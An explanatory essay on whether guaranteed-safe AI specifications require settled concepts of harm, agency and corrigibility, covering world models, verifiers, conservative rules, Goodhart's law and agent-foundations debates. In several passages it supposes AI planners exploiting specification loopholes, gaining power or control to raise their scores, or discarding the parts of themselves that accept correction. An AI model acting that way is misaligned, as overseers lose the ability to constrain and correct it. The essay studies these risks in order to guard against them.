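# Whether guaranteed-safe AI specifications depend on unresolved concepts such as harm, agency and corrigibility

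## What a guaranteed-safe AI specification contains

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for giving an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee is a proof, relative to a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, that the system's behaviour stays within written limits, or a proven bound on the probability that it does not. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others set out the shared framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They object that current practice relies mainly on testing a system and patching the faults found, which gives no guarantee about untested cases.

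The idea comes from ordinary engineering. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, a podcast interview with two of the co-authors, Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, Ammann recalled that about a quarter of bridges in the 1870s fell down within ten years, while engineers can now give a calibrated probability that a particular bridge will fail under a particular load. Goldhaber hoped for similar estimates for AI systems in areas such as power infrastructure, for example a one-in-a-million chance that a system's plans leave the permitted operating range. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) has since listed "guaranteed safety by design" among its research areas, and the UK's Safeguarded AI programme funds similar work.

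A safety guarantee needs a specification that states what is being guaranteed. Critics doubt that anyone can write a good one while concepts such as harm, agency and deference to human control remain so unclear. Whether this doubt is fair depends largely on what writing a specification involves.

### A robot in a warehouse

Under Definition 3.1 of the 2024 paper, an AI system is guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier together. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and the safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds how far it does, and issues a certificate that others can audit. If the right world model or specification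 is uncertain, the definition allows a set of candidates or a probability distribution over them.

Suppose the owner of a warehouse wants a robot that carries boxes to stay at least half a metre away from people. The world model consists of equations for how the robot and the people move, the specification is the half-metre condition, and the verifier is a theorem prover. Ammann said in the interview that the world model is separate from the AI system. If the robot runs on a neural network, the framework works the same way whether or not that network has its own internal model of the warehouse.

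In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) proved something very close to this using KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion. They first had to settle what to prove, and they list "what safety even means for an autonomous robot" among the subtle conceptual difficulties. The owner's rule that the distance must always exceed half a metre cannot be proved as it stands, because a person can walk up to a parked robot and the robot can do nothing to prevent it. Mitsch and colleagues therefore proved a weaker condition, passive safety, which requires the robot's distance to every obstacle to be greater than zero whenever the robot is moving. The warehouse rule follows from this if the edge of a half-metre ring around each person counts as the obstacle.

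The proof turns on a stopping distance. Let v be the robot's speed, b the braking it can count on, and V the fastest that anyone walks. The robot needs v/b seconds to stop and covers v²/2b metres while it does so. A person heading straight for it covers at most V·v/b metres in the same time. So the robot can always stop first if

distance > v²/2b + V·v/b.

Mitsch and colleagues showed that this inequality is an invariant while the robot moves. The starting conditions guarantee it, every cycle of decision and motion preserves it, and the safety condition follows from it. For a robot travelling at 2 metres per second, with braking of 2 metres per second squared and people who walk at up to 1.5 metres per second, the right-hand side is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 metres. A real controller also reacts with a delay. If the robot might accelerate at 1 metre per second squared for a tenth of a second before its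 next decision, the sum rises to about 3.03 metres. The robot may then speed up only when it is more than 3.03 metres from the ring, or 3.53 metres from the person. The theorem uses variables instead of these numbers, so one proof covers every choice of speed, braking and delay.

That proof gives a definite yes, but the framework also allows weaker results. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann objects that critics present a false choice between total certainty and mere estimates. A verifier might prove an upper bound on a probability, for instance that a component has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C while it operates. Or it might prove only that a computed bound would become correct if the computation ran for long enough, which is weaker because the bound may still be wrong at any given time.

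### Outcomes, inputs and outputs

The half-metre rule is about outcomes. Where the robot and a person will be in one second depends on the motors, the floor and the person, none of which is part of the robot's software. A verifier cannot prove anything about them without equations that describe them, so a specification about outcomes needs a world model.

A specification can instead mention only the controller's inputs and outputs. For example, it might require that whenever the range sensor reads less than 3.53 metres, the output must not be "accelerate". The verifier can check this rule against the controller alone, for every possible reading, without a model of the warehouse. But the rule is meant to protect people, and it does so only if the sensor reads correctly, the brakes perform as the manufacturer promised and nobody walks faster than 1.5 metres per second. The world model contained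 these same assumptions, but now they are outside the proof and no verifier checks them.

"Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (Zave and Michael Jackson, 1997) distinguishes requirements, which concern the environment, from specifications, which a machine can meet at its boundary with the environment, and from the domain knowledge that connects the two. Andrew Dickson, a critic whom Ammann quotes at length, gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers verified that its onboard software would run as designed, but they had no proof about the physical process of landing on Mars. Writers on guaranteed-safe AI use "specification" for both requirements and specifications in this sense, and much of the disagreement over how much a specification guarantees comes from readers who have one kind in mind while the author has the other.

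### What the model leaves open

No model of a warehouse is exact, which raises a worry about outcome specifications. Proponents answer that the model need not be exact, provided that it errs in the right direction.

In Mitsch and colleagues' model, a moving obstacle may choose any direction and any speed up to V, and may choose again at every cycle. The model assigns no probabilities to these choices. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism, and it means a proof must hold for every possible choice, including those of a person trying to get hit. A probabilistic model would instead require someone to estimate how often people step into a robot's path, and if the estimate were wrong, the guarantee would be too.

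The model is a sound over-approximation, which means it allows everything that can really happen and some things that cannot. For example, the people in it can reverse direction instantly at full walking speed. A proof that covers all these possibilities also covers the real ones, but the robot may keep farther away from people than it has to. Ammann gives the example of a model that claims only that a temperature will stay below 50. The claim is inexact but can still be true, which is all the guarantee needs. A model can also combine probability and nondeterminism by using a set of probability distributions instead of just one.

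Soundness fails when the model leaves out something that exists in reality. The warehouse model, for example, does not cover a worker who runs at 3 metres per second. Starting 3.53 metres away, that worker can reach the robot before it stops, even though the theorem is correct. Mitsch and colleagues state that formal verification cannot show whether a model is realistic. Their remedy, which Ammann also recommends, is a monitor that compares the model with sensor readings while the robot runs and switches to a cautious fallback if the two diverge.

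People dispute how widely the method applies. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape, wrote in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that it is "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations are feasible without being vacuous, and that monitoring would be pointless if anyone believed in the guarantee. The remark about monitoring seems unfair, since the guarantee was always conditional on the model and the monitor tests that condition. The complaint about feasibility is harder to answer. Another commenter asked Ammann to sketch a sound over-approximation of human psychology, since the post lists manipulation of people among the dangers. The warehouse model only has to bound how fast people move, so it can leave out what they believe or want. Nobody has an equally simple bound on what a persuasive argument can do to a listener.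 Ammann concedes much of this, saying that the method suits domains with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not chatbots.

### Levels of specification

The 2024 paper ranks safety specifications on eight levels, from 0 to 7. At level 0 there is no specification, and any safety the system has comes implicitly from its training. At level 7 the specification encodes everything people might want in all contexts. The levels in between differ in how much of the specification a machine has learned from data and how much people have written or checked.

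Level 7 needs an account of harm and of nearly everything else people care about, while Level 0 needs none because it defines nothing. At the levels in between, the need for an account of harm depends on the property that the specification expresses, and a highly rigorous specification can express a very modest property. An engineer can write the half-metre rule by hand in a formal language without any notion of harm, but would get stuck on defining "harms" when trying to write "the robot never harms anyone" in the same language. A learned specification might instead classify scenes using thousands of examples that people labelled safe or unsafe, and it would then contain some notion of harm that nobody has stated.

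Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and hard to formalise, which is one reason several of them look for specifications that avoid the word.

### Where a concept can enter

Avoiding the word in the formula does not amount to avoiding the concept, though. There are other ways in.

The plainest is the predicate, the condition that the verifier checks. If the specification forbids harm, then harm must have a mathematical definition, and the definition has to say whether a bruise counts, or a fright that makes someone drop a box. (The rival definitions in the literature also disagree about what to compare the outcome with.) The half-metre rule keeps harm out of the predicate. It does not keep out every debatable notion. Mitsch and colleagues began from the intuition that a robot is safe if "no collision can ever happen where the robot is to blame", and blame is hardly a term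 of physics. They never defined it. They wrote down four conditions instead, each of which divides responsibility differently:

- *Static safety* requires the robot never to touch a stationary obstacle, and assumes that obstacles never move.
- *Passive safety* requires the robot to be at rest if a collision happens.
- *Passive friendly safety* also requires the robot to leave a moving obstacle enough room to brake. If the people in the warehouse need half a second to react and slow down at 1.5 metres per second squared, this adds another 1.5 metres to the clearance.
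- *Passive orientation safety* excuses the robot for collisions with things that it could not see, as long as it stayed within the area that its sensors covered.

Each condition is precise and provable. No theorem says which one a warehouse ought to adopt.

A concept can also enter through the world model's vocabulary. The half-metre rule refers to people, so the model must represent people, and somebody has to decide what in the building counts as a person. They must decide, for example, whether the ring goes around a forklift driver's body or around the whole forklift, treated as a fast obstacle, and whether a hand reaching through a shelf counts. Zave and Jackson called the link between a formal term and the world a designation, which the University of Waterloo course glossary *Terminology* defines as "an informal description of the meaning" of a basic term that refers to the environment.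 The description stays informal however rigorous the proof is. This causes little trouble for people and forklifts, since inspectors can look at the cases and agree, but it may cause a great deal if the model needs variables for "the operator's intention" or "an agent". The meaning of such terms matters considerably to Dalrymple's plan in *A list of core AI safety problems*. Dalrymple expects advanced systems to produce plans too complex for people to check, and hopes that people will be able to check the specification and the ontology (the things and properties the model includes) instead. To do that, they would have to understand the ontology's terms.

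The last component is an informal argument that a system which meets the specification is safe. The half-metre distance was presumably chosen because a robot that far away cannot strike anyone. But a robot that parks across a fire exit satisfies passive safety, and so does one that halts in front of a forklift too late for the driver to brake. Mitsch and colleagues describe this second fault themselves, remarking that passive safety lets a robot "go kamikaze" by stopping in unsafe places. Recognising these as faults takes some grasp of harm, because the formula permits both. A proxy such as distance can diverge from what it stands for, and a capable optimiser may cause this divergence, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. It is unclear how precise the grasp of harm must be, though the people who noticed the second fault had no definition of harm to work from.

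### Three claims

Much of the argument about guaranteed-safe AI runs together three claims that need different evidence.

Hardly anyone denies that *some* specifications need concepts such as harm, agency and corrigibility. A specification that forbids harm needs an account of harm, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) concedes that such an account is hard to give. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, makes the stronger argument that no specification can capture harm completely if something outside the specification determines what counts as harm. That would be a problem for level 7, which requires a complete specification. The argument has less force against a rule that aims only to be sufficient for safety in one building and that also forbids plenty of harmless behaviour.

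A stronger claim is that *all useful* specifications need these concepts. If this means that every useful specification has harm in its predicate, the warehouse robot is a counterexample. If it means that the informal argument behind every useful specification relies on some idea of harm, the robot fits the claim, as does every guard rail and circuit breaker. The second reading is true but not very interesting, because engineers have long managed with an everyday idea of harm. The claim worth debating lies between these readings and is that, for the systems that matter most, either the everyday idea is too vague to support the informal argument or the world model cannot be written without terms such as "agent" or "manipulate".

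The remaining claim, that researchers must settle the concepts before the engineering starts, does not follow from the others. A specification might need a concept that researchers clarify along the way, or that a machine learns from examples. Dovetail, a group in agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are), is a fair example of those who do work on the concepts first. Its *Our research agenda* describes the problem as finding definitions that researchers will generally accept as capturing the relevant properties of AI systems. It also calls this work separate from "provably safe" AI, which Dovetail is not currently pursuing. On the other side, Ammann writes that guaranteed-safe AI is not trying to solve agent foundations. On these descriptions, the two programmes could run in parallel for years without interfering with each other.

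A critic who argues that a specification must wait until its concepts are resolved also has to show that errors in an early specification will be hard to undo. In the warehouse robot's specification, they are easy to fix. If half a metre turns out to be too little, the owner can widen the ring to a metre without a new proof, because the theorem holds for all values. But a mistake in a specification for whether a powerful AI system accepts correction could leave people unable to change the specification at all.

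## The case for clarifying the concepts first

The people who most want the concepts settled first are thinking of AI systems far more capable than a warehouse robot. Such a system would search through plans no person has thought of, and some would meet the letter of a specification in ways its writer never considered. These critics doubt that an everyday idea of harm is good enough for judging such plans, even if it may be good enough for the plans people come up with.

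### Deconfusion

Much of this thinking comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that published its first agenda on agent foundations in 2014. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) called the goal of its research "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. If infinity plus eight is still infinity, what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides? A ten-year-old has no coherent answer, and Soares thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. Later mathematicians, including Georg Cantor, worked out better concepts, which students can now learn without Cantor's talent.

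Useful work often comes before clear concepts, though. Soares mentions Michael Faraday, who explored electromagnetism by intuition and filled hundreds of pages with laboratory notes before James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few lines of mathematics. Archimedes did useful work in calculus thousands of years early. Soares takes these cases as evidence that a field moves quickly once someone has made its intuitions precise. They are equally good evidence that people can get a long way without precision, so the case for waiting has to depend on something specific to AI.

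Soares argues that the more powerfully a system optimises, the more precisely researchers must be able to aim it, yet he admits he has trouble explaining even "optimization" and "aiming" without talking nonsense. Powerful systems may also be built before these concepts are clear. Evolution produced human brains without any theory of minds, and those brains ended up pursuing things that merely correlated with reproductive success, and even invented birth control.

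One of Soares's examples shows how a missing concept could block a specification. Nobody worries that a chess program will take over the world, however fast its computer, because it reasons only about a chessboard. Some of the dangers seem to begin when a system reasons about the real world. A hunter-gatherer who believes the forest is full of spirits is reasoning about the real world and the chess program is not, but Soares could not state the difference. Without a statement of that difference, an engineer could not write a predicate to certify that a system does not reason about the real world.

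### Goodhart's law

In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), John Wentworth explains the need for precision with a story about a Soviet nail factory. Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it produced, and it produced huge numbers of nails too small to use. When they switched to rewarding total weight, it produced heavy lumps of steel. Number and weight were both reasonable proxies for useful nails until somebody had a strong reason to increase them, an example of Goodhart's law.

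Wentworth applies the law to a system that learns from human judgements of good and bad and therefore gets better at producing things that look good. A similar problem affects specifications, even though a specification limits what a system may do and does not set its goal, because a system pursuing some other goal within that limit will tend to find whatever the limit does not rule out.

Suppose the warehouse owner wants no more than 40 near misses a week between robots and people. Cameras record nine out of ten near misses, so the owner writes a specification that allows at most 36 recorded near misses a week. A planning program searches for the plan that delivers the most boxes within this limit. The limit works as intended for nearly all plans, but one plan in a thousand sends the robots at full speed down aisles that the cameras barely cover. Such a plan causes 300 near misses a week,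 of which the cameras record only 30. It also delivers more boxes than any ordinary plan because the robots rarely slow down.

A program that examines ten plans at random has about a 1% chance of finding a plan like this (1 − 0.999¹⁰). One that examines 10,000 has a better than 99.99% chance, and it will choose the plan if it finds it. The programs differ only in how much they search, and a verifier could correctly certify that either one's choice satisfies the specification.

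The argument for clarifying concepts first generalises from cases like this. A specification is a stand-in for what its writer cares about, and the writer checks it against their own judgement in the cases they can think of. A strong search reaches cases that nobody checked, and it favours those where the stand-in is more lenient than the writer would have been. The stand-in therefore has to be right in every case the search can reach. Since nobody can check all of those cases one by one, the alternative is to understand the concept well enough to prove that the stand-in captures it.

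Taylor and colleagues at MIRI (2016) reported that, in their experience, simple attempts to specify objectives formally usually turned out, on inspection, to reward behaviour that nobody intended. Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI accept most of the argument for clarifying the concepts first, but they deny that a specification must be right in every case, because a rule that errs only by being too strict would still keep people safe.

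### True names

Wentworth calls a formula that holds up under heavy optimisation a "True Name", and offers an example to show that such formulas exist. In it, engineers try to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio by designing it so that the radio signal has zero correlation with the signals inside. This condition is precise, but it doesn't prevent leaks. Suppose the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the radio signal is its square. The correlation is zero because the cases of −1 and 1 cancel out. But an eavesdropper can still tell from the radio signal whether the internal signal is 0, which reveals about 0.92 of the internal signal's 1.58 bits of information.

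The engineers could instead require zero mutual information between the radio signal and the internal one, so that no eavesdropper, however clever, could learn anything about the internal signal from the radio. Both conditions are mathematical, but only zero mutual information captures the idea of a leak, so writing a concept in formal language does not by itself solve the problem. Wentworth's test for a True Name is to show, by proof and by observation, that systems which satisfy the formula also have the other properties people expect of the concept.

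For AI, Wentworth wants a True Name for human values or for a substitute such as corrigibility. People who try to define these soon find that they also need to define optimisation, goals and abstraction, which is why an engineering question starts to sound like philosophy.

The radio example proves that Goodhart's law has exceptions, but it is much weaker evidence that values or corrigibility will be among them. In the comments on *Why Agent Foundations?*, readers asked for a range of examples instead of one, and pointed out that engineers work with tolerances because nobody has perfect mathematical knowledge of hardware. The radio condition also covers only radio, so the device might still leak information through heat or sound.

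Wentworth also grants that people sometimes succeed without a True Name. Competition and reputation solved the problem of bad nails long before anyone had a robust formal theory of either. One-time pads, which are ciphers with a random key as long as the message, seemed obviously secure before anyone could prove it. Wentworth's reply, which is strongest where a failure would be irreversible, is that people also repeatedly got markets and encryption wrong, sometimes disastrously, and that it is seldom obvious in advance which parts matter.

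### Definitions without experiments

Dovetail shares this view of the problem. Alex Altair, who leads the group, called deconfusion the "sole guiding principle" of an earlier plan, *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023). Altair described the aim as using proofs to understand how systems behave. Altair also collects examples for testing definitions. For instance, a definition of optimisation should make sense of biological evolution, a ball rolling down a hill and a bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle.

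In *Agent Foundations: Not Really Math, Not Really Science* (2025), Altair is "pretty sure" that some concept of corrigible agents marks a real division in nature, and expects to find it through mathematics, without experiments. The precedent is the theory of computation, where Alan Turing worked out in 1936 what computers can and cannot do, before anyone had built a general-purpose one.

One commenter on the post objected that computation may be unusual in having such a tidy definition, and that we have no reason to trust a theory of agents on future AI models if we can't test it on humans or current models. Another reader replied with a list of concepts that came largely from thinking, including information theory and Einstein's account of simultaneity. The objection seems at least partly right, because a theorem about corrigible agents is true whether or not any real system is corrigible,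 so someone eventually has to compare the definition with actual machines. That comparison is the same informal step that connects a world model's "person" with the people in a warehouse.

### Objections to the world model

Some of the best-known critics of guaranteed-safe AI are pessimistic for different reasons. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) observes that formal verification derives its guarantees from complete sets of rules, which physics, chemistry and biology don't have. Even with complete rules, initial conditions would be very hard to measure accurately enough to prove strong conclusions about the real world. Engineers have known this for decades, and Dickson is puzzled that advocates of formal verification for AI have mostly dismissed it.

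Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who later dismissed the idea of useful over-approximations, gave similar reasons in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). Hatfield-Dodds said that one kind of proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. About 40% of the RNA in humans is unknown, and researchers recently found that some RNA assembles itself into rectangles in the gut, but have hardly any idea why. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write formally verified software, but does not regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

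Neither objection depends on what "harm" means. For example, a rule might forbid a DNA synthesis machine from ever making a sequence that could start an epidemic. People understand well enough what an epidemic is, but they cannot compute from an arbitrary sequence whether it would cause one.

Proving that a system meets a specification can also be infeasible. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects results on this, including Agarwal's on deciding whether a system satisfies an alignment property on every possible input. For feed-forward neural networks the problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases, and for architectures that can run any program no general method exists. These results concern arbitrary systems, but an engineer can choose a system that is easy to verify, and the paper accepts that narrow problems may be solvable under restricted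 conditions. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, current methods cannot support strong assurances about how frontier systems behave, though further work may help.

If these critics are right, better science, data and proof methods have to come first. Even a perfect definition of harm would not answer their objections. Their criticism is a good reason to doubt guarantees about the open world. But it supports settling the concepts first only where the missing science is about something like persuasion, because nobody is sure what that science should measure.

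### The claim that harm is impossible to specify

In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Robin Young (2025) asks how anyone can expect to encode harm for an AI in the open world when medicine has failed to specify it fully after millennia of effort. Surgeons amputate limbs to save lives, and chemotherapy can prolong a life while making it worse. If a hospital can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries, the choice that minimises harm depends on whether "harm" means the total or the worst individual case.

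In *What is Harm?*, Young turns this into a theorem. Let O be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and S the specification. The entropy H(O) measures in bits how uncertain someone is about O beforehand, and the mutual information I(O;S) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. The theorem states that

I(O;S) < H(O),

so some uncertainty always remains. Young gives a proof sketch with two premises. Because O is external to the specification, it contains information that the specification lacks. Perfect capture would require the specification to determine O completely. These contradict each other, so perfect capture is impossible.

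The first premise assumes what the proof is supposed to show. Suppose a safety inspector tosses a coin for each aisle in the warehouse and closes the aisles that come up heads. The result is external to the robot's software and has one bit of entropy per aisle, but the owner can copy the list of closed aisles into the specification, which then captures the result completely. Young's 2025 conference paper adds that the inequality follows from the data processing inequality, the standard result that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. That result establishes only "less than or equal to", and the coin tosses show that equality is possible.

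Young's stronger conclusion requires that harm, unlike the list of aisles, has no settled answer to copy. This is plausible for the triage case. But if there is no fact about which choice does less harm, the specification has not missed anything, and the trouble is that people want different things. Measuring H(O) by how much people disagree, as Young does, blurs this distinction. If everyone agreed that the same half of a set of equally likely situations was harmful, H(O) would be one bit even though no one disagreed.

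Even if the theorem were true, it would not rule out partial specifications. In an example with 1,000 equally likely situations, 100 are harmful. A cautious rule forbids 500 situations, including all the harmful ones. A looser rule forbids 90 of the harmful situations and nothing else, so it permits the other ten. Young proposes I(O;S)/H(O) as a measure of alignment, where lower values mean a more dangerous system. The cautious rule scores 0.23 and the looser one 0.83, even though only the looser one permits harm. The cautious rule scores low because it also forbids 400 harmless situations, which reduces its usefulness but not its safety.

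Young would probably accept much of this. *What is Harm?* describes its target as "complete or near-complete" specifications and suggests that physical harms may be easier to specify than psychological ones. The conference paper proposes hardware that limits a machine's speed, force and reach whatever its software does. Those limits are partial specifications, similar to the robot's stopping rule.

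A doubt remains about the cautious rule. The example assumes that all 100 harmful situations are among the 500 the rule forbids, and in practice somebody would have to show this. They probably can for collisions, but people who disagree about what counts as manipulation, or who have not imagined all the forms it might take, could easily write a rule that permits some of it.

Economists and lawyers have long worked with incomplete specifications. According to *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), a complete contract would bring about the desired behaviour in every state of the world, but actual contracts fall short of this and rely on outside structure, such as courts and customs, to fill the gaps. The paper suggests building AI that can fill them the way people do. A verifier cannot do this because it checks a plan only against the written condition, so the comparison with contracts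 is less reassuring than it first seems. *The Specification Trap* (2025) identifies the danger as "closure", where a specification stays fixed while circumstances change, and expressly does not claim that specification is useless.

### Which confusions matter

Researchers in agent foundations disagree about how much needs clarifying. Cole Wyeth's post *We are confused about agency* (LessWrong forum, 17 February 2026) criticises the slogan in its title, which people in the field often use to argue for delaying AI development until certain mathematical work is finished. Wyeth is about 65% confident that the slogan is wrong. Economics, statistics, game theory and learning theory all study agents, and Wyeth thinks they very likely supply most of the necessary concepts already. Agency may be like biological life, which has a few general principles and many different mechanisms, and so be more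 intricate than confusing.

Wyeth does find some particular topics confusing and wants research to focus on the ones that matter for safety. One is how to build a powerful learning system whose knowledge people can read. Another is corrigibility, and what it would mean for one system to reliably let another correct it.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, replied that this misdescribes the slogan. The standard theory treats an agent as something that maximises expected utility, and Ngo thinks it has enough anomalies to suggest that a much better theory exists. He thinks researchers should follow the clearest anomalies, wherever they lead. A physicist before Einstein might have said that equations involving space and time already worked well and that people should only study confusions relevant to their immediate problems. Ngo thinks that would have been a mistake.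 Wyeth answered that AI safety is an engineering problem, more like landing on the Moon than inventing relativity, and saw no reason to expect an elegant theory of agents with limited computing power. Ngo then accepted that they mainly disagreed about whether such a theory exists.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, pointed out that biologists before Darwin also had an extensive literature, and that a biologist just after Linnaeus might have thought a good classification system had cleared up the confusion. Having a lot of theory is therefore weak evidence of having the right concepts. Wyeth conceded that people lack the concepts needed for alignment, but thought it a strategic mistake to study what minds are in general in order to learn what trust is. As programmers know, it is often easier to design something that works predictably than to verify something arbitrary.

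Another commenter said that being "confused about agency" means not knowing how to design an agent with useful, quantifiable properties. The commenter contrasted this with nuclear engineering, where an engineer can calculate a power plant's output and radiation. Guaranteed-safe AI is meant to provide roughly that kind of knowledge. If Wyeth is right, engineers can write many specifications now but must wait to write those that need corrigibility or another concept that is still unclear.

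Benson-Tilsen's reply to Wyeth is harder to accommodate. A mind that can modify itself may discard some parts and keep others, and without a general understanding of minds, nobody can tell which parts will last. So a proof that a system accepts correction might be about a component that the system later removes. A specification could forbid self-modification, but its author would have to decide what counts as self-modification in a system that keeps learning or writes its successor's code.

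## The case that conservative specifications are enough

A safety rule can go wrong by permitting something dangerous or by forbidding something harmless. The rules set by the nail planners and the warehouse owner with the cameras permitted too much. Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI would accept many needless prohibitions to avoid that mistake, and they argue that someone can write such a cautious rule without knowing the exact boundary between safe and dangerous.

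### Sufficient conditions and proxies

Let S be the set of all safe states and Q the set of states that a specification allows. If every state in Q is also in S, and a verifier proves that the system never leaves Q, then the system never leaves S. This argument does not require a definition of S. People can disagree about whether a slow robot is safe at thirty centimetres, and the half-metre rule will still protect them as long as half a metre is enough.

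In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) call such predicates "conservative" because they aim to be sufficient for safety but not necessary. One of their examples requires an AI system to have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world. This is stricter than safety requires, since most influence is harmless and some is the reason people want AI systems. But it also rules out any incentive to do something dangerous, such as seizing a power station.

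A proxy can look just like a conservative rule until something searches hard for exceptions. Let p be the share of plans that satisfy a rule and are dangerous anyway. A program that examines n plans at random finds at least one of these with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Under the owner's limit of 36 recorded near misses a week, p was one in a thousand, so a program that examined 10,000 plans was almost certain to find a dangerous one. If the owner also bans the robots from every aisle that the cameras do not fully cover, the cameras record every near miss, and no plan that satisfies the limit can cause more than 36. Then p is zero, and the formula gives zero however large n is. The owner loses the use of some aisles, including a few that were safe.

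This works only if the rule has no exceptions. A rule with very few exceptions is only a better proxy, because if one plan in a billion were an exception, a program that examined ten billion plans would have a more than 99.99% chance of finding one.

Another advantage of conservative rules over the nail factory's targets is that they can be fully satisfied. The factory could always make more nails, whereas a robot that keeps its half metre gains nothing under the rule by staying farther away. Dalrymple and colleagues insist that a system must be able to satisfy a specification completely, because that relieves the pressure to optimise further. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple points out that this pressure can return if a planner maximises its chance of avoiding a catastrophe, since it can always raise that chance a little by gaining more power over events. Dalrymple would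 therefore cap the score at a reasonable probability, such as 98%, so that a plan that reaches the cap scores no better for seizing more control.

### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

A sufficient condition is harder to find for a system that could endanger everybody than for a warehouse. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a 2022 forum post under the name davidad, Dalrymple conjectured that one exists for such a system. The post outlines a plan for ending the period of acute risk from AI. People would build a world model with AI's help, a planner would search for a policy inside that model, and a verifier would check the policy before anyone deployed it. Dalrymple has since marked the post as largely outdated, but the conjecture still underlies much of the proponents' case.

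"Deontic" means having to do with duties and prohibitions. The deontic sufficiency hypothesis states that there is a set of features with these properties:

- People can understand the features.
- Each feature assigns a number in (−∞, 0] to every finite trajectory in the world model.
- People can be reasonably confident that if all the features are near 0, existential safety is highly probable.
- Bringing all the features to 0 is feasible, with high probability, using technology within the reach of science.

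A trajectory is a whole course of events up to some end date, including what the AI system does. Dalrymple scores trajectories because a score for the final state alone might let the ends justify the means. The range (−∞, 0] makes each feature a prohibition. A trajectory that breaks no rule scores 0, worse violations score lower, and nothing earns a positive score.

Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation that Dalrymple proofread, give an example from Dalrymple. Someone who has no deep understanding of music can still be confident that their hearing is safe if the sound pressure level stays below 80 decibels. As a feature, this could be

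f = −max(0, L − 80),

where L is the loudest level in the trajectory. A concert that peaks at 95 decibels scores −15. A string quartet at 70 decibels and an empty hall both score 0, although one of them is a much better evening out. The formula contains no theory of music, and whoever uses it doesn't need to know whether a single second at 85 decibels would have done any damage.

However, the limit protects hearing only from sound, and an infection can also make someone deaf. A set of features for existential safety would need to cover every route to disaster, and the hypothesis is partly a bet that people can understand such a set.

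"Existential safety" concerns the survival of humanity and its future, which is much narrower than the absence of harm, so a trajectory could score 0 and still include plenty of injustice. The feasibility requirement excludes rules that are safe only because nobody could follow them. In a footnote, Dalrymple adds that for an initial period the features would score only the difference that the system's own actions make. Without an allowance like this, a war already under way could presumably push a feature below 0 whatever the system did.

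In the hypothesis, Dalrymple asks for reasonable confidence in a high probability of safety, which is less than a proof that every state in Q is in S. The argument needs safety to be highly probable on *each* trajectory that scores near 0, so that a strong planner can do little with the remaining risk. If safety is highly probable only on average over those trajectories, the planner might pick out the exceptions, and the features would be proxies after all.

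Dalrymple places the wanted property Q between two others:

all principles that ideal human values would endorse ⇒ Q ⇒ don't kill everyone.

The ideal here is "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought it through. The arrow on the right means that Q is sufficient for survival. The arrow on the left means that any future satisfying all the ideal principles would also satisfy Q, so Q would never forbid a truly good future. Dalrymple calls the space between the ideal and survival a "vast moral gulf" and thinks it plausible that some natural property lies within it, perhaps one about respecting the boundaries between living things and their surroundings.

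The arrow on the left may be too strong a requirement. According to Kolly and Segerie, Dalrymple expects that rules about boundaries could prevent deaths from violence or pandemics, but probably not from cancer, because cancer is inside the body and treating it would cross the boundary. Ideal human values would presumably favour curing cancer. If so, this candidate for Q forbids something good, but it could still be enough for survival, which is what the safety argument requires.

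### Preventing catastrophe instead of specifying value

The hypothesis lets Dalrymple give up on specifying what people value. *A list of core AI safety problems* proposes specifying the absence of a catastrophe, and perhaps a few limited constructive tasks such as supplying clean water. The 2022 post also suggests specifying a minimum of good things, such as everyone keeping access to enough resources to maintain at least their previous standard of living.

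Dalrymple compares these requirements to laws. People's informal judgements of outcomes are inconsistent, both between people and within one person. Dalrymple credits much of the reduction in bad things over human history to increasingly formal bright lines around definitely bad acts. A ban on murder, for example, is useful even without a theory of the good life. However, a formal specification has no equivalent of the courts that fill gaps in laws and contracts.

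A commenter on *Safety First*, a forum post that collects Dalrymple's statements on the hypothesis, wrote that a manual on how not to kill the orangutans in your zoo is probably a few hundred pages at most and overlaps a good deal with the equivalent manual for humans, while a manual on how to make humans happy would take up roughly half a library. The comparison makes it plausible that survival is much simpler to specify than happiness, although a zoo manual, unlike an AI specification, doesn't have to withstand a reader who is searching it for loopholes.

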